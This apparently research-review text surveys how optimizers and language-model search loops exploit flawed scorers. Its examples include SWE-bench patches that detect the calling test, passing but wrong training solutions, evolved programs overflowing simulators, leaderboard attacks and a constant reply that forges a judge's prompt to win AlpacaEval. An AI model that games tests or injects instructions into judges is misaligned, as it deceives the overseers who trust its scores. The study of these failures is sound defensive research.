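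| Image collection | Training error | Test error | Bound, all prompts equally likely | Bound, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.3% | 2.8% | 12.8% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.2% | 18.0% | 47.1% | 26.6% |
| OfficeHome | 7.0% | 11.5% | 60.1% | 26.0% |
| ImageNet (handwritten prompts) | 24.3% | 25.6% | 44.8% | 31.9% |

Test errors were at most 4.5 points above training errors, although the search was as greedy as possible. Akinwande and colleagues also replaced a growing share of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones. Accuracy on training and test images fell together, so the search could not find prompts that fitted the wrong labels.

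Fluency may not explain much of this, though. Penalizing improbable tokens during the search hardly made the prompts more coherent. A prompt of a few words leaves little room to memorize noise, whether or not it makes sense.

A classifier with a tighter bound can still be less accurate. With 20 images per class from CIFAR-10, the prompts had a test error of 13.8% and a bound of 63%. An ordinary classifier on the same image features had a test error of 3.8%, but its bound was far above 100% and so useless. The bounds also assume that CLIP's own training data didn't include these training images, which nobody outside its developer could check.

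Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, studied a case closer to everyday prompt writing. They used an optimizer to search for a prompt that would make Gemini 2.0 Flash recognize hate speech, using at most a few hundred comments. Optimizing for accuracy produced a long definition with a training error of 8.7% and a test error of 14.1%. Optimizing for the best bound, with a language model that had first read a short description of the task, produced "Is this hate speech?", which had a training error of 13.1% and a test error of 11.2%.

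The short prompt's bound was 46.8%, which is loose for a classifier that is wrong 11% of the time, but the long prompt's bound was 163%. The confidence intervals for all the test errors overlapped, so the experiment doesn't establish that the short prompt is better.

None of these bounds protects against a flaw in the scorer. They limit the difference between a candidate's score on the problems used to choose it and its score on new problems graded by the same scorer. The scheduler that drops ninety jobs scores 20 on both, so the difference is zero. It might even have a tighter bound than a scheduler that runs every job, because a program that handles ten jobs and stops can be short and simple, and a language model tends to give such programs a higher probability.

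### An attacker that returns the correct fix

Sometimes the most natural way to pass a test is to do what the test's author wanted. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found that this can happen even when a model is trying to cheat. He used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, each of which asks for a repair to a real software project. The procedure was:

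1. An attacking model receives the bug report, the tests that a repair must pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, with the instruction that its answer must not be this fix.
2. It writes up to three patches that should pass the tests without solving the problem. Those in which it has enough confidence go through the benchmark's real test suite.
3. A program compares each passing patch with the reference fix, first as text and then by running both on 6 to 12 inputs that another model has chosen.

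A patch counts as an exploit only if it behaves differently from the reference fix on some input. Such a patch could still be a valid alternative repair, so Rajan also gives a stricter count, which includes only differences on an input that the bug report describes. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, these are averages over three runs:

| Attacker | Tasks with an exploit | Tasks with an exploit, strict count |
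|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, fix shown | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, fix shown | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, fix withheld | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Some of the exploits were blatant. One patch changed its behaviour only when it detected a call from a particular test function, and another worked only for the exact file names in the test. The stronger model found exploits for more than twice as many tasks, so greater ability doesn't keep a model near the intended solution once someone has asked it to cheat.

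Some patches intended as exploits turned out to be real fixes. When the attacker was not shown the reference fix, 28 of its 91 passing patches (31%) matched it. When it was shown the fix as something to avoid, only 6 of 141 did (4%). The model sometimes labelled such patches correctly, calling one supposed exploit a "minimal true fix". Rajan's explanation is that when a bug needs only a small change, the shortest patch that passes the tests is the correct one.

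Memorization could also explain the matches, since SWE-bench Verified is public and the model may have seen the fixes in training. Either way, withholding the fix nearly halved the share of tasks with an exploit. Knowing the correct fix seems to help the model write an exploit, because it can then see what to avoid.

Counting every passing patch as an exploit therefore overstates the problem. Sonnet 4 passed the tests on 14 tasks, but on three of them it passed only with the correct fix. Without the comparison, those three would have counted as exploits and raised its rate from 22.4% to 28.6%.

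### What happens when nobody asks for an exploit

In most search loops, the model is prompted for a real solution, so Rajan's checks of ordinary work resemble them more closely. He examined patches and terminal sessions from agents that were told to solve the problem and whose work passed the tests. Some came from public data for training coding models, and the rest from two public leaderboards.

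| Source | Passing solutions checked | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith (training data) | 873 | 6.9% |
| R2E-Gym (training data) | 485 | 5.4% |
| Open-SWE-Traces (training data) | 384 | 2.3% |
| DeepSWE (leaderboard) | 1,344 | 0.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (leaderboard) | 142 | 2.8% |

Language models made all the final judgements, and the probes can miss errors. Another audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE runs, though it used different runs and a different rule for what counts as wrong. Much of the difference between the audits probably comes from how strictly one reads the task, but it is large enough that the low rates in the table need some caution.

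Many of the wrong solutions looked like incomplete repairs, but a few were much worse. One SWE-smith patch made an exception for the exact path that the test checked, and another detected the test's random seeds and looked up the answers in a table. Both patches passed and became training examples.

Still, the agents usually solved the problem even when a wrong answer could have passed. Rajan's 12 confirmed wrong patches on DeepSWE came from eight tasks, so the original tests for each of those tasks accepted at least one wrong answer. He wrote new tests for all eight and ran them on every patch that had passed the original tests, from every model on the leaderboard. Of these 437 patches, 406 also passed the new tests.

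A pass-or-fail scorer helps to explain this. An exploit can't score higher than a correct fix, so selection has no reason to prefer it. Suppose a search picks at random among the passing candidates, and write *h* for the probability that a draw is an honest success. In a long search, the chance that the winner is an exploit approaches

*p* / (*p* + *h*)

With pass-or-fail scoring, a preference for plausible answers protects a search only where plausible answers also tend to be correct. If the model writes an exploit in 1.5% of draws and a correct fix in 20%, about 7% of the candidates that pass are exploits. Going from 200 candidates to 20,000 doesn't change that share. But if the task is hard and only 0.1% of draws are correct, 94% of the candidates that pass are exploits, even though the model writes exploits at the same rate as before.

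This makes it hard to tell from a leaderboard how much models gain from weak tests. Across 134 submissions to SWE-bench, models passed the tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could exploit 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of the same difficulty. This gap is weak evidence of widespread cheating, because it is almost the same, 27.1 points, for all tasks on which Sonnet 5.5 could pass the tests in any way, including with the correct fix. When Rajan pooled three attack runs and compared exploitable tasks only with others that the attacker could pass, a modest gap remained that chance would produce about 1.4% of the time.

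When Rajan used language models to repair the tests, many of the new tests looked plausible but didn't work. Of those that gave a clear result on the reference fix, 61.9% rejected it because of errors such as a wrong import path. A judging model then assessed whether each test would block the exploit it was written for. Of the 61 positive verdicts that could be checked by running the code, 30 were wrong. In the cleanest comparison, the judge counted seven of eight exploitable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

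Language models are good at writing tests that look right, as these did. Rajan's remedy is to run every new test on both the correct solution and the exploit. A later version of the system with this requirement produced working tests for 290 of the 324 wrong fixes he had found in the SWE-smith data.

### Wrong outputs that no attacker submitted

Rajan also found flaws that a capable attacker missed. In Terminal-Bench-Science, an agent must produce scientific results, such as fitted parameters or a reconstructed map, and a grading program checks the numbers. Rajan gave a coding agent with Sonnet 5.5 an hour per task to get a passing grade using any of at least three kinds of attack. Unlike BenchJack, this agent could not read the scoring code. It failed on all 61 tasks it finished.

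He then tried a much cruder method that used no language model. A program spoiled the correct outputs for 40 tasks in standard ways, such as scaling the numbers, adding noise, shuffling rows or replacing values with "not a number". Five graders accepted some of the 780 wrong outputs this produced. One passed a map whose values were all 1.34 times too large. Another checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full marks to a table in which every location was "not a number".

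The attacking agent had finished four of these five tasks and failed on all four. Separate single-attempt attacks had missed all five. A model looking for a shortcut would have little reason to submit a table without locations, because such a table looks like a failed calculation.

However, the crude method had a big advantage because it started from the correct answer. An agent that has no map gains little from knowing that a map can be 34% too strong and still pass. The result shows that an informed attacker can overlook flaws in a grader, but blind edits to an empty file would probably not have found them either.

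### A race between two discoveries

A narrower kind of experience apparently kept an agent from exploiting the Minecraft glitch. Dharna and colleagues describe the case. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI wanted an agent that plays with a mouse and keyboard, as people do. They first used a small set of labelled recordings to train a model that infers which keys a player has pressed from consecutive video frames. They used this model to label a huge collection of online Minecraft videos, then trained a second model on those videos to imitate the players. Finally, they trained the second model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for obtaining items on the way to a diamond.

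The reward program had a flaw. If a player clicks an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory before the crafting grid fills up, the item appears in the inventory without being crafted. The player can't use it, but the reward program counted it as obtained. The agent that started from the general model learned to collect the reward for a crafting table this way. It never had a real one, so it couldn't make even a wooden pickaxe or complete the rest of the task.

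The agent that started from a model of the game's opening minutes avoided the glitch. Baker's team guessed that this was because it had a stronger habit of crafting properly. Both agents had learned from people, so human-like behaviour in general was not enough to prevent the trick. Each step of it, clicking an item and closing a menu, is ordinary play.

Dharna and colleagues add that an agent that has already learned to craft properly tends to abandon the trick if it finds it later. A fake table earns an immediate reward but blocks the larger rewards for mining. So it matters which behaviour the agent discovers first, and the ratio *p*/(*p* + *h*) applies again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent fakes a table once in 1,000 attempts. If it builds a real one once in 10,000, it will discover the fake first 91% of the time. If early training raises the rate of real tables to once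 in 100, that falls to 9%, even though the agent is still just as likely to try the trick.

This explanation remains a guess, because nobody reported how many attempts each agent needed, and the two starting models may have differed in other ways. The case also depends on honest play scoring better in the end. That condition doesn't hold for the scheduler, where dropping ninety jobs scores 20 and no honest program comes close to that score.

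Program search can similarly get stuck on its first discovery. Zhang and colleagues argue that a language model explores less freely than random mutation because it always proposes improvements to the programs in its prompt. In their runs, the most successful models stayed close to whatever scored well. This tendency keeps a model near the intended solution until an exploit scores highest, and then keeps it near the exploit.

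### Does an honest proposer look for flaws?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that a capable agent need not search for inputs that fool its own evaluator. In his main example, one child wants to work hard at school, and another wants his mother to judge that he is working hard. At first they behave alike. As they grow cleverer, the second child has reason to look for weaknesses in his mother's judgement, but the first has no reason to fool himself, because that wouldn't get his work done.

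Turner supported this with two observations about how people plan. People compare a few ideas that come to mind rather than ranking every possible action, so they rarely come across the bizarre plan that would exploit an error in their judgement. And someone who can foresee that a line of thought would end in self-deception has a reason not to pursue it. In the scheduler example, a model would treat the missing check as a bug to report if it wanted the jobs done, but as something to exploit if it wanted a high score.

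Critics replied that a short list of plans is only as safe as the process that wrote it. They also pointed out that training can give an agent a slightly wrong goal just as easily as a programmer can write a slightly wrong evaluator. For example, an agent trained to pursue diamonds could learn to pursue pictures of diamonds instead.

Turner's argument is about what the agent is trying to do, which he distinguished from using an evaluator during training. In a search loop, though, a separate program keeps whichever candidate scores highest. Even if the model tries to write a good scheduler every time, the loop favors any program that scores higher than it should, including one that does so because the model made a mistake. This is probably how the cache program that lost its length limit won.

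*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that an AI system that relies on a helper model is more likely to exploit it if the helper supplies the signal that training optimizes, and less likely if the optimization pursues a goal largely independent of the helper's output. The scorer in a search loop supplies the optimized signal by design, so it is more likely to be exploited. A separate check that plays no part in selection is less likely to be exploited, which is a good reason to keep one.

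In terms of the ceiling, Turner's argument is about *p*, and the objection is about *n*. Suppose that a model trying to solve the task writes an exploit by accident once in 100,000 draws, and that a model trying to raise the score does so once in 50. If any exploit outscores every honest program, exploits win this share of searches:

| Proposer | 200 candidates | 100,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
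| Tries to solve the task | 0.2% | 63% |
| Tries to raise the score | 98% | nearly 100% |

The honest model makes a very large difference in the short search, but an exploit probably wins in the long one even though the model never looked for a flaw.

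## What does blind search find that an informed proposer passes over?

Long before language models were used in search, programs that made random changes and kept the best results also exploited flaws in their scorers. These programs had no intentions and no training text, so selection alone must have led them to the flaws. Many of their exploits look absurd, and a sensible programmer would probably not have tried them. It is unclear whether a language model would have missed them, because almost nobody has run both kinds of search on the same flawed scorer.

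### Three exploits from simulated evolution

Digital evolution copies candidates, changes the copies at random, and lets those that do well produce more copies. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories in which the results surprised the people running the search.

In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software for stopping aircraft as they land on a carrier. An incoming plane hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software sets the pressure on the drums. A physics simulator scored each program, with better scores for lower stress on the plane, hook, cable and pilot. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it almost immediately produced programs with nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. These programs created forces too large for the simulator to store, so the values rolled over to zero, which earned a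 perfect score. Random changes to a control program can easily produce extreme values that an engineer who wants a gentle landing has no reason to try.

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved the bodies of soft robots made of cells. To save computing time, their simulator took larger time steps when a robot had fewer cells. The search produced robots with only a few cells, whose lowest cells could sink into the ground between steps without the simulator detecting a collision. The simulator then corrected this by pushing the robot upward, and the energy this added made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. Cheney's team had to raise the minimum body size, increase the damping on contact with the ground and change the time-step calculation.

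The third case looks like deception. Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop them from evolving faster replication. His system measured each mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms now stopped replicating when they received those inputs. He changed the inputs to match the normal environment, but the rates still rose. The organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication, so one that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent.

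Every organism that replicated quickly during the test was deleted, so the only ones left were those that happened not to. If a language model had instead written a program that behaves differently under test, many readers would suspect intent.

None of the three accounts gives a number of evaluations. The most specific timing in any of them is "almost immediately", so we can't determine the time to first exploit from them. Lehman and colleagues also chose their stories from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so the stories show that blind search can find such flaws but not how often it does.

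### Why random edits reach absurd candidates

How often a random edit rule writes a given program depends on how many edits lead to it, regardless of how odd the program looks. In an honest example from the same collection, Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved the control settings of small robots with two wheels and two light sensors. The textbook way to reach a light is to let each sensor drive the opposite wheel, so that the robot steers towards the brighter side. Some of the evolved robots instead reached the light by spinning in lopsided circles. Watson and Ficici worked out that a huge range of settings produces spinning, while the textbook solution needs a delicate balance and occupies a tiny part of the search space. Spinning was also more robust. Blind search will likewise tend to reach an exploit first if exploits occupy more of the search space than honest solutions do.

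Some exploits are especially easy to reach by deleting code. GenProg, a tool that repairs programs by evolving changes to them, scores each version by the number of tests it passes. Researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. This is a more extreme version of the scheduler that drops ninety jobs. A programmer asked to fix a sorting function would be unlikely to try returning an empty list every time.

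Partial credit can also lead blind search to an exploit, as when a scheduler's score rises with each job it drops. In Cheney's simulator, each lost cell lengthened the time step, so even a slightly smaller robot could have gained a little free energy. Ofria's organisms could also improve gradually, because even a small chance of passing the test was an advantage. Random edits take almost no compute to produce, so the search can try many useless ones between such gains.

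Scores can jump when the scorer gives no partial credit. In another GenProg experiment, the scorer compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores although they were clearly broken. One of them had deleted the answer files, which made the scorer give every program full marks.

The clearest example of a flaw that a language model could not have learned about from training text is a bug in the Atari game Q\*bert. A team at the University of Freiburg used a simple evolutionary method to train a player, which completed the first level in a particular sequence. The game then failed to advance and kept awarding points, and the score reached nearly a million. The earlier record was around 24,000. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, had not known of the bug. A language model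 could have found it only by playing the game or studying its code.

This doesn't make blind search better at finding strange flaws in general. Dharna and colleagues note that earlier algorithms missed the hallucination trick in NetHack. But Rajan's spoiled outputs, produced without a language model, exposed flaws in scientific graders that an attacking model had overlooked. In the evolution stories, nobody ran a language model on the same simulator. A current model might do well there, since numerical overflow is a standard programming error and the collection has been public since 2018. Some of the flaws that surprised people are probably familiar to a model trained on their accounts.

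### Prompts that nobody would write

Searches over text have also produced candidates that no sensible writer would propose. AutoPrompt (2020) added "trigger" tokens to the input of models such as BERT and replaced them one after another to improve performance on tasks such as sentiment analysis. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) explains that AutoPrompt used gradients, which estimate how each replacement would change the result. The search therefore used information about the model's internals but none about what the words meant. RLPrompt (2022) searched for prompts with reinforcement learning. For sorting news articles, such searches returned prompts like "StaffAreaFocusHardware Advisory", which could outperform carefully written instructions.

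An unreadable prompt is not necessarily an exploit. If the goal is accuracy and the prompt is just as accurate on new questions, it serves the goal. Wang, Hu and Bing (2025), in *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, studied such a case, where the target was ordinary quality. Their system, PromptQuine, starts from a normal prompt that contains a solved example. It deletes one to four random tokens at a time and keeps the versions that score well. These are the average test accuracies on six classification tasks, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct doing the tasks:

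| Method | One example in the prompt | Four examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Promptbreeder (a language model rewrites the instructions) | 75.8% | 75.2% |
| PromptQuine (random deletion) | 77.5% | 81.3% |

EvoPrompt, another method in which a language model writes the instructions, reached 73.6% with one example, and RLPrompt reached 67.5%. PromptQuine's lead over Promptbreeder is small with one example and clear with four. But its results depend heavily on the layout of the original prompt. On one task, changing the layout moved accuracy by up to 14.3 points.

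Selection accounted for most of the evolutionary search's success. Wang and colleagues also drew 1,000 pruned prompts at random and compared them with 1,000 from the evolutionary search. Random drawing was very inefficient at finding prompts better than those from a simple token-by-token search, and it fell further behind as prompts grew longer.

*BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) describes a case much closer to a scorer flaw. The task is to reconstruct a question from its answer, and the score is the probability that a language model gives this answer after reading the candidate question. The experiments used 371 question-answer pairs and a model of about one billion parameters. One established method, GCG, uses gradients to suggest replacement tokens and keeps the best one. Starting from random tokens, it often found nearly unreadable strings that scored higher than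 the real question. Since the goal was a question that people can understand, these strings owe their high scores to a flaw in the scorer.

Nando Tezoh and colleagues trace the problem to a missing term. The search maximizes

log *P*(answer | question)

but the most likely question also depends on how probable the question was to begin with, so the score should be

log *P*(answer | question) + log *P*(question)

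The second term is a plausibility prior written into the scorer. When it was added to GCG, a search that started from random tokens still ended in unreadable prompts. A better method started with a fluent draft from a language model, used language models to suggest most of the changes, and accepted or rejected each change by a rule based on both terms. It produced the most readable questions, with confidence slightly below that of the real ones. The prior thus worked best with a proposer that also favoured ordinary text.

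Melamed and colleagues found that tokens rare in the training data are more common in optimized prompts than in ordinary ones. They suggest that the model may have learned too little about these tokens, which would give the search a stronger signal to follow. A language model asked to write a prompt would seldom use such tokens, so it would tend to pass over this kind of high-scoring candidate.

A model can sometimes make sense of the strings. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) reports that models can partly put scrambled keywords back into their natural order. But another model may not be able to read the same string. *AdaBoosting Text Prompts for Vision-Language Models* (2026), which studies models that match images and text, found that prompts transferred better between models when they stayed close to readable language. It suggests that less readable prompts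 may overfit one model. A held-out set of questions would not reveal this if the same model answered them, so an operator who plans to switch models needs to test the prompts on the new one.

Language models can also find odd prompts if someone asks for them. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) told a model to write instructions unrelated to the task, such as a persona or a ritual, and filtered out any that contained task-related words. In each of three rounds, they kept the best five of 24 candidates and had the model write 24 variations. Across seven benchmarks, a 27-billion-parameter model averaged 73.2% accuracy with the resulting prompts and 68.0% with those from PromptWizard, which optimizes prompts for the task. With three other models, the irrelevant prompts scored between 0.4 points worse and 3.6 points better than PromptWizard's.

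The instructions also required the model to answer the question directly, which may explain some of the gain. The target was again ordinary accuracy, and the prompts were fluent sentences with only their subject matter being strange. Still, the model found these candidates within about a hundred tries, despite its usual preference for relevant instructions. A sentence in the prompt can weaken this plausibility prior, so an operator can't rely on it.

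### Climbing a leaderboard with random answers

The purest case of search without meaning needs no text or programs at all. In a machine-learning competition, participants submit predictions for data whose correct labels are hidden, and a public leaderboard shows each submission's score on some of those labels. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that climbs the leaderboard without looking at the data. If every label is 0 or 1, it goes like this:

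1. Submit *k* lists of random zeros and ones, and record their scores.
2. Keep the lists that got at least half of the labels right.
3. For each label, take a majority vote among the kept lists, and submit the result.

A random list gets 50% of *n* labels right on average, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√*n*), which is 0.8 percentage points for 4,000 labels. The attacker keeps the better-scoring half of the lists, which averages about 50.6%, so each kept list is slightly more likely to be right than wrong on any given label. As more lists vote, this advantage adds up in proportion to their number, while the random disagreement between them grows only with the square root of that number. With *k* submissions, the majority's lead over 50% is therefore roughly proportional to √(*k*/*n*), so four times as many submissions double it.

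With a normal approximation, the lead is about 0.23 × √(*k*/*n*) as long as *k* is well below *n*. For 4,000 labels, this gives much more than picking the best single list:

| Random submissions | Best single list | Majority of the kept lists |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% |
| 400 | 52.3% | 57.1% |
| 1,600 | 52.7% | 63.9% |

Each of these lists is still right only half the time on labels that the leaderboard doesn't use. Blum and Hardt confirmed this in a simulation with 4,000 public labels and 8,000 others.

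The attack exploits a flaw in the scoring procedure. Participants can collect as many scores as they like on the same hidden labels, and each score reveals a little about those labels. Rounding the scores hardly helps, because the attack works even if they are accurate only to about 1/√*n*, or 1.6 points here. A program-search loop that reuses its test problems has the same weakness, although a short prompt has little room to store thousands of answers.

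The lists are random, but the method for using them depends on knowledge, because someone had to realize that a majority vote would combine the lucky guesses. Blind search just keeps the highest-scoring list, which is the best single list in the table, and its score barely changes.

Participants who try to predict well may never encounter this flaw. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions from 200 teams in a contest on photo quality and found that public scores differed from the other scores by no more than chance would produce. The best entries tended to fail on the same photos, and combining lists of predictions that share errors gains less than combining independent ones. The teams also averaged only about nine submissions each, so few had much opportunity to overfit.

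The defence, called the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Each new best is harder to beat, so the number of random lists that succeed grows only with the logarithm of *k*, and the attacker has few lists to combine. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) points out that the attack works again if the attacker opens a new account for every submission.

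### Random and model-written edits to the same programs

*Large language model based mutations in genetic improvement* (Brownlee, Callan and colleagues, 2025) compared blind and informed proposers at making five open-source Java projects run faster. The blind proposer randomly copied, deleted, replaced or swapped statements. The informed proposers were language models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, that received a block of code and wrote alternatives. For each project, the researchers drew 1,000 edits of every type and ran the project's tests.

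| | Random statement edits | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that passed the tests, on average | 12% | 77% |
| Unique edits | 78–94% | 3–79%, depending on project and prompt |

The language model produced working code much more often than random edits did, but it repeated itself far more. Some of its passing edits were also useless because they left the code unchanged or changed only a comment. Two smaller models passed the tests in 31% and 7% of cases, so language models did not always beat random edits.

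Random edits were also faster to produce and test. On one project, Commons-Net, Brownlee and colleagues could evaluate 1,000 random edits in the time they needed for 127 from GPT-3.5. At the average pass rates, about 120 of the random edits and 98 of the model's would work. The gap in speed almost disappeared on another project, where running the tests took most of the time.

In a second experiment, each method had the same number of evaluations to find edits that passed the tests and reduced running time. The largest improvement on every project came from a language model. This suggests that informed edits can be worth their extra time when the goal is a real improvement.

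In both experiments, the researchers targeted ordinary quality and assumed that the tests were valid, so their data can't show which proposer finds scorer flaws sooner. An edit that deletes necessary work will look like a speed gain if no test checks for that work, as with the scheduler that drops jobs. Random deletion might find such gaps often, and its greater variety could help, but someone would have to inspect the fastest programs to check.

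### A constant reply that wins

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) clearly targeted a scorer flaw. It attacked benchmarks in which a judging model compares two replies to an instruction. The attack used a "null model", a program that returns the same text for every instruction. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 instructions, and a person would never prefer such a reply on any of them.

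The researchers first had ChatGPT write dozens of persuasive replies. In some, ChatGPT assured the judge that the reply was accurate, relevant and complete. With GPT-4 as the judge, the replies won less than 1% of comparisons. The researchers then designed a reply by hand that imitated the layout of the judge's own prompt, so that the judge would mistake a forged instruction and two empty answers for the real ones. This reply exploited GPT-4's tendency to prefer whichever of two equal answers came first.

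Finally, they added a string of tokens in front of the designed reply and improved it by random search. Each step changed some tokens at random and kept the change if it made the judge more likely to choose the null model. The search used public instructions, not those of the benchmark. These are the win rates on AlpacaEval, adjusted for the length of the replies:

| Constant reply | Judge: GPT-4 | Judge: Llama-3-8B | Judge: Llama-3-70B |
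|---|---|---|---|
| Designed by hand | 76.8% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| Designed by hand, then random search | 86.5% | 95.4% | 95.1% |

The best verified win rate from a real model at the time was 57.5% with GPT-4 as judge. Against GPT-4, most of the gain came from knowing how the judge's prompt was laid out, and 384 steps of random search added less than ten points. A random string without the forged reply did not work. The forged reply alone barely affected the Llama judges, perhaps because they followed instructions less well, but up to 8,192 steps of random search raised the win rate from almost nothing to about 95%.

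The random search measured the judge's probability of choosing the null model, so a change that raised this probability from 0.1% to 0.2% counted as progress even though the reply would still have lost. The Llama searches also started from the designed reply, so they don't show that random tokens alone would have succeeded.

ChatGPT's failure fits the idea that language models propose sensible-looking answers and miss the ones that work. Its replies read like attempts to persuade a person, while the successful reply exploited the way a model reads a document. However, the comparison is unfair because ChatGPT supplied a few dozen texts, whereas the random search received feedback at every step. BenchJack would be much more likely to try a forgery like this one, because its list of flaw patterns includes instructions hidden in answers.

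Zheng and colleagues also tested a filter that rejects improbable text. They set its limit at the improbability of GPT-4's least probable reply, so that it would not reject honest answers. The designed reply stayed below that limit, so the filter would have let it through.

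## Do repeated rounds find flaws faster than independent draws from the same model?

Random search beat the judging models using feedback that ChatGPT never received. To measure what feedback adds, researchers can keep the same language model and compare independent sampling with a loop in which the model sees earlier candidates or their scores, or edits programs that have already scored well. None of the studies that make this comparison also ran random edits on the same scorer, so they can't show whether either method beats blind search.

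A loop can produce many logged exploits in two ways. It can find the first exploit sooner (discovery), and it can use an existing exploit as the parent of many later candidates (amplification).

Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance of writing a scheduler that drops jobs when no earlier scheduler has done so. A search of 1,000 independent draws will produce one such exploit on average, and 63% of searches will produce at least one. Now suppose a loop has the same chance of producing a first exploit, but a third of the candidates after that copy it. The share of searches with an exploit is still 63%, but the average number of exploits rises to about 120. The loop doesn't find the flaw any faster, but it can do more harm, because the copies use up budget that could have gone to programs that run every job, and later versions of a scheduler that drops two jobs may drop ninety.

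### Sixty plans for each set of rules

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. Its benchmark, SocioHack, treats laws and company rules as scorers. In one case, a model plans a journey under an airline's ticket conditions and earns points for arriving cheaply. The main set contains 32 real rule systems with loopholes that regulators or companies later closed by amendment. The researchers removed the amendments and used them as a list of known flaws. The model never saw this list and wasn't prompted to look for loopholes.

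One round goes like this:

1. The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads the rules and the scoring criteria and writes six plans.
2. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, translates each plan into actions from a fixed list, works out their consequences in a simulation, and counts the points.
3. Each successful exploit becomes a patch, a new rule that forbids it.
4. The next round starts with the longer list of rules.

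Liu and colleagues gave each of four methods a budget of 60 plans, the number produced in ten rounds. In independent sampling, the model wrote all 60 from the original rules. Iterative prompting followed the rounds but left the model unchanged. Evolutionary prompting started from independently sampled plans, then had the model combine two high-scoring ones and alter the result. Reinforcement learning adjusted the model's weights after each round to make high-scoring plans more likely.

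| Method | Known loopholes covered by the first exploit | Covered by all exploits | Exploits that matched a known loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 33.75% | 53.75% | 84.34% |
| Iterative prompting | 31.87% | 42.81% | 79.32% |
| Evolutionary prompting | 43.44% | 53.44% | 78.73% |
| Reinforcement learning | 44.37% | 61.25% | 90.85% |

The percentages are consistent with ten known loopholes per rule system, or 320 in total. If that is the total, reinforcement learning found 196, independent sampling 172, evolutionary prompting 171 and iterative prompting 137. When the model's weights stayed fixed, repeated rounds found no more loopholes than independent draws.

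These results are about discovery, because the patches forbid every exploit already found and the loop gains nothing by copying one. The patches may also explain why iterative prompting did so badly. One plan can use many loopholes at once, and the airline plan that reinforcement learning produced matched nine of the ten amendments. An independent draw can repeat a known exploit and add a new one, but under the patches the known exploit disqualifies the whole plan.

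The first column shows how many loopholes the first successful plan covered, regardless of how many plans came before it, so it doesn't measure time to first exploit. If that plan came from the first round, training had not yet changed the model, so reinforcement learning's ten-point lead over independent sampling would need another explanation, such as chance.

Chance could also account for some of the 7.5-point lead in the second column. In one rule system, on insider trading, coverage varied between 30% and 60% with no clear trend as Liu and colleagues changed the strength of a training constraint. Averaging over 32 systems reduces such swings but doesn't remove them. The budget of 60 plans also leaves out the computing power that reinforcement learning needs for its weight updates. Gemini seems fairly reliable at matching plans to loopholes, since it agreed with human annotators on 93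 of 100 pairs.

Gemini also rated how feasible the exploits were, on a scale from 1 to 4. Reinforcement learning averaged 2.80, iterative prompting 2.78 and evolutionary prompting 1.91. Liu and colleagues suspect that evolutionary prompting produced plans with invented institutional details. The ratings do not cover independent sampling, so its plans may have been just as feasible as those from reinforcement learning.

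Reinforcement learning had the largest share of exploits that matched no known loophole, 12.8% after near-duplicates were removed. Liu and colleagues count these as novel, although each one also lowers the precision in the last column of the table. Some may be real loopholes that nobody has closed. In a system on drug patents, for example, later patches resembled reforms that the US Congress has considered but not passed.

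Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five rule systems, and the number of distinct loopholes grew throughout, reaching between 12 and 65 per system. Some of these were old loopholes reworded to comply with a patch. The highest scores came much earlier, in the first two rounds for airline tickets and credit cards. Each patch makes a high score harder to get, so the early peaks don't necessarily mean that the search had run out of new exploits.

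### Did the model already know the loopholes?

The historical loopholes came from news reports, forums and policy documents, so Qwen had probably read about many of them. The airline plan used the common name "hidden city" ticketing for buying a ticket to a more distant city and getting off at the stopover, so Qwen may have only had to remember that trick.

Two further sets of rule systems test this in part. For the first, GPT-5.1 wrote 20 realistic institutions with planted loopholes, and people checked them. For the second, it moved the same 20 systems to invented worlds, such as a magical academy or an interstellar alliance, and kept the scoring and mechanics identical. These are the shares of known loopholes covered:

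| Method | Historical rules | Realistic institutions | The same in invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Iterative prompting | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary prompting | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
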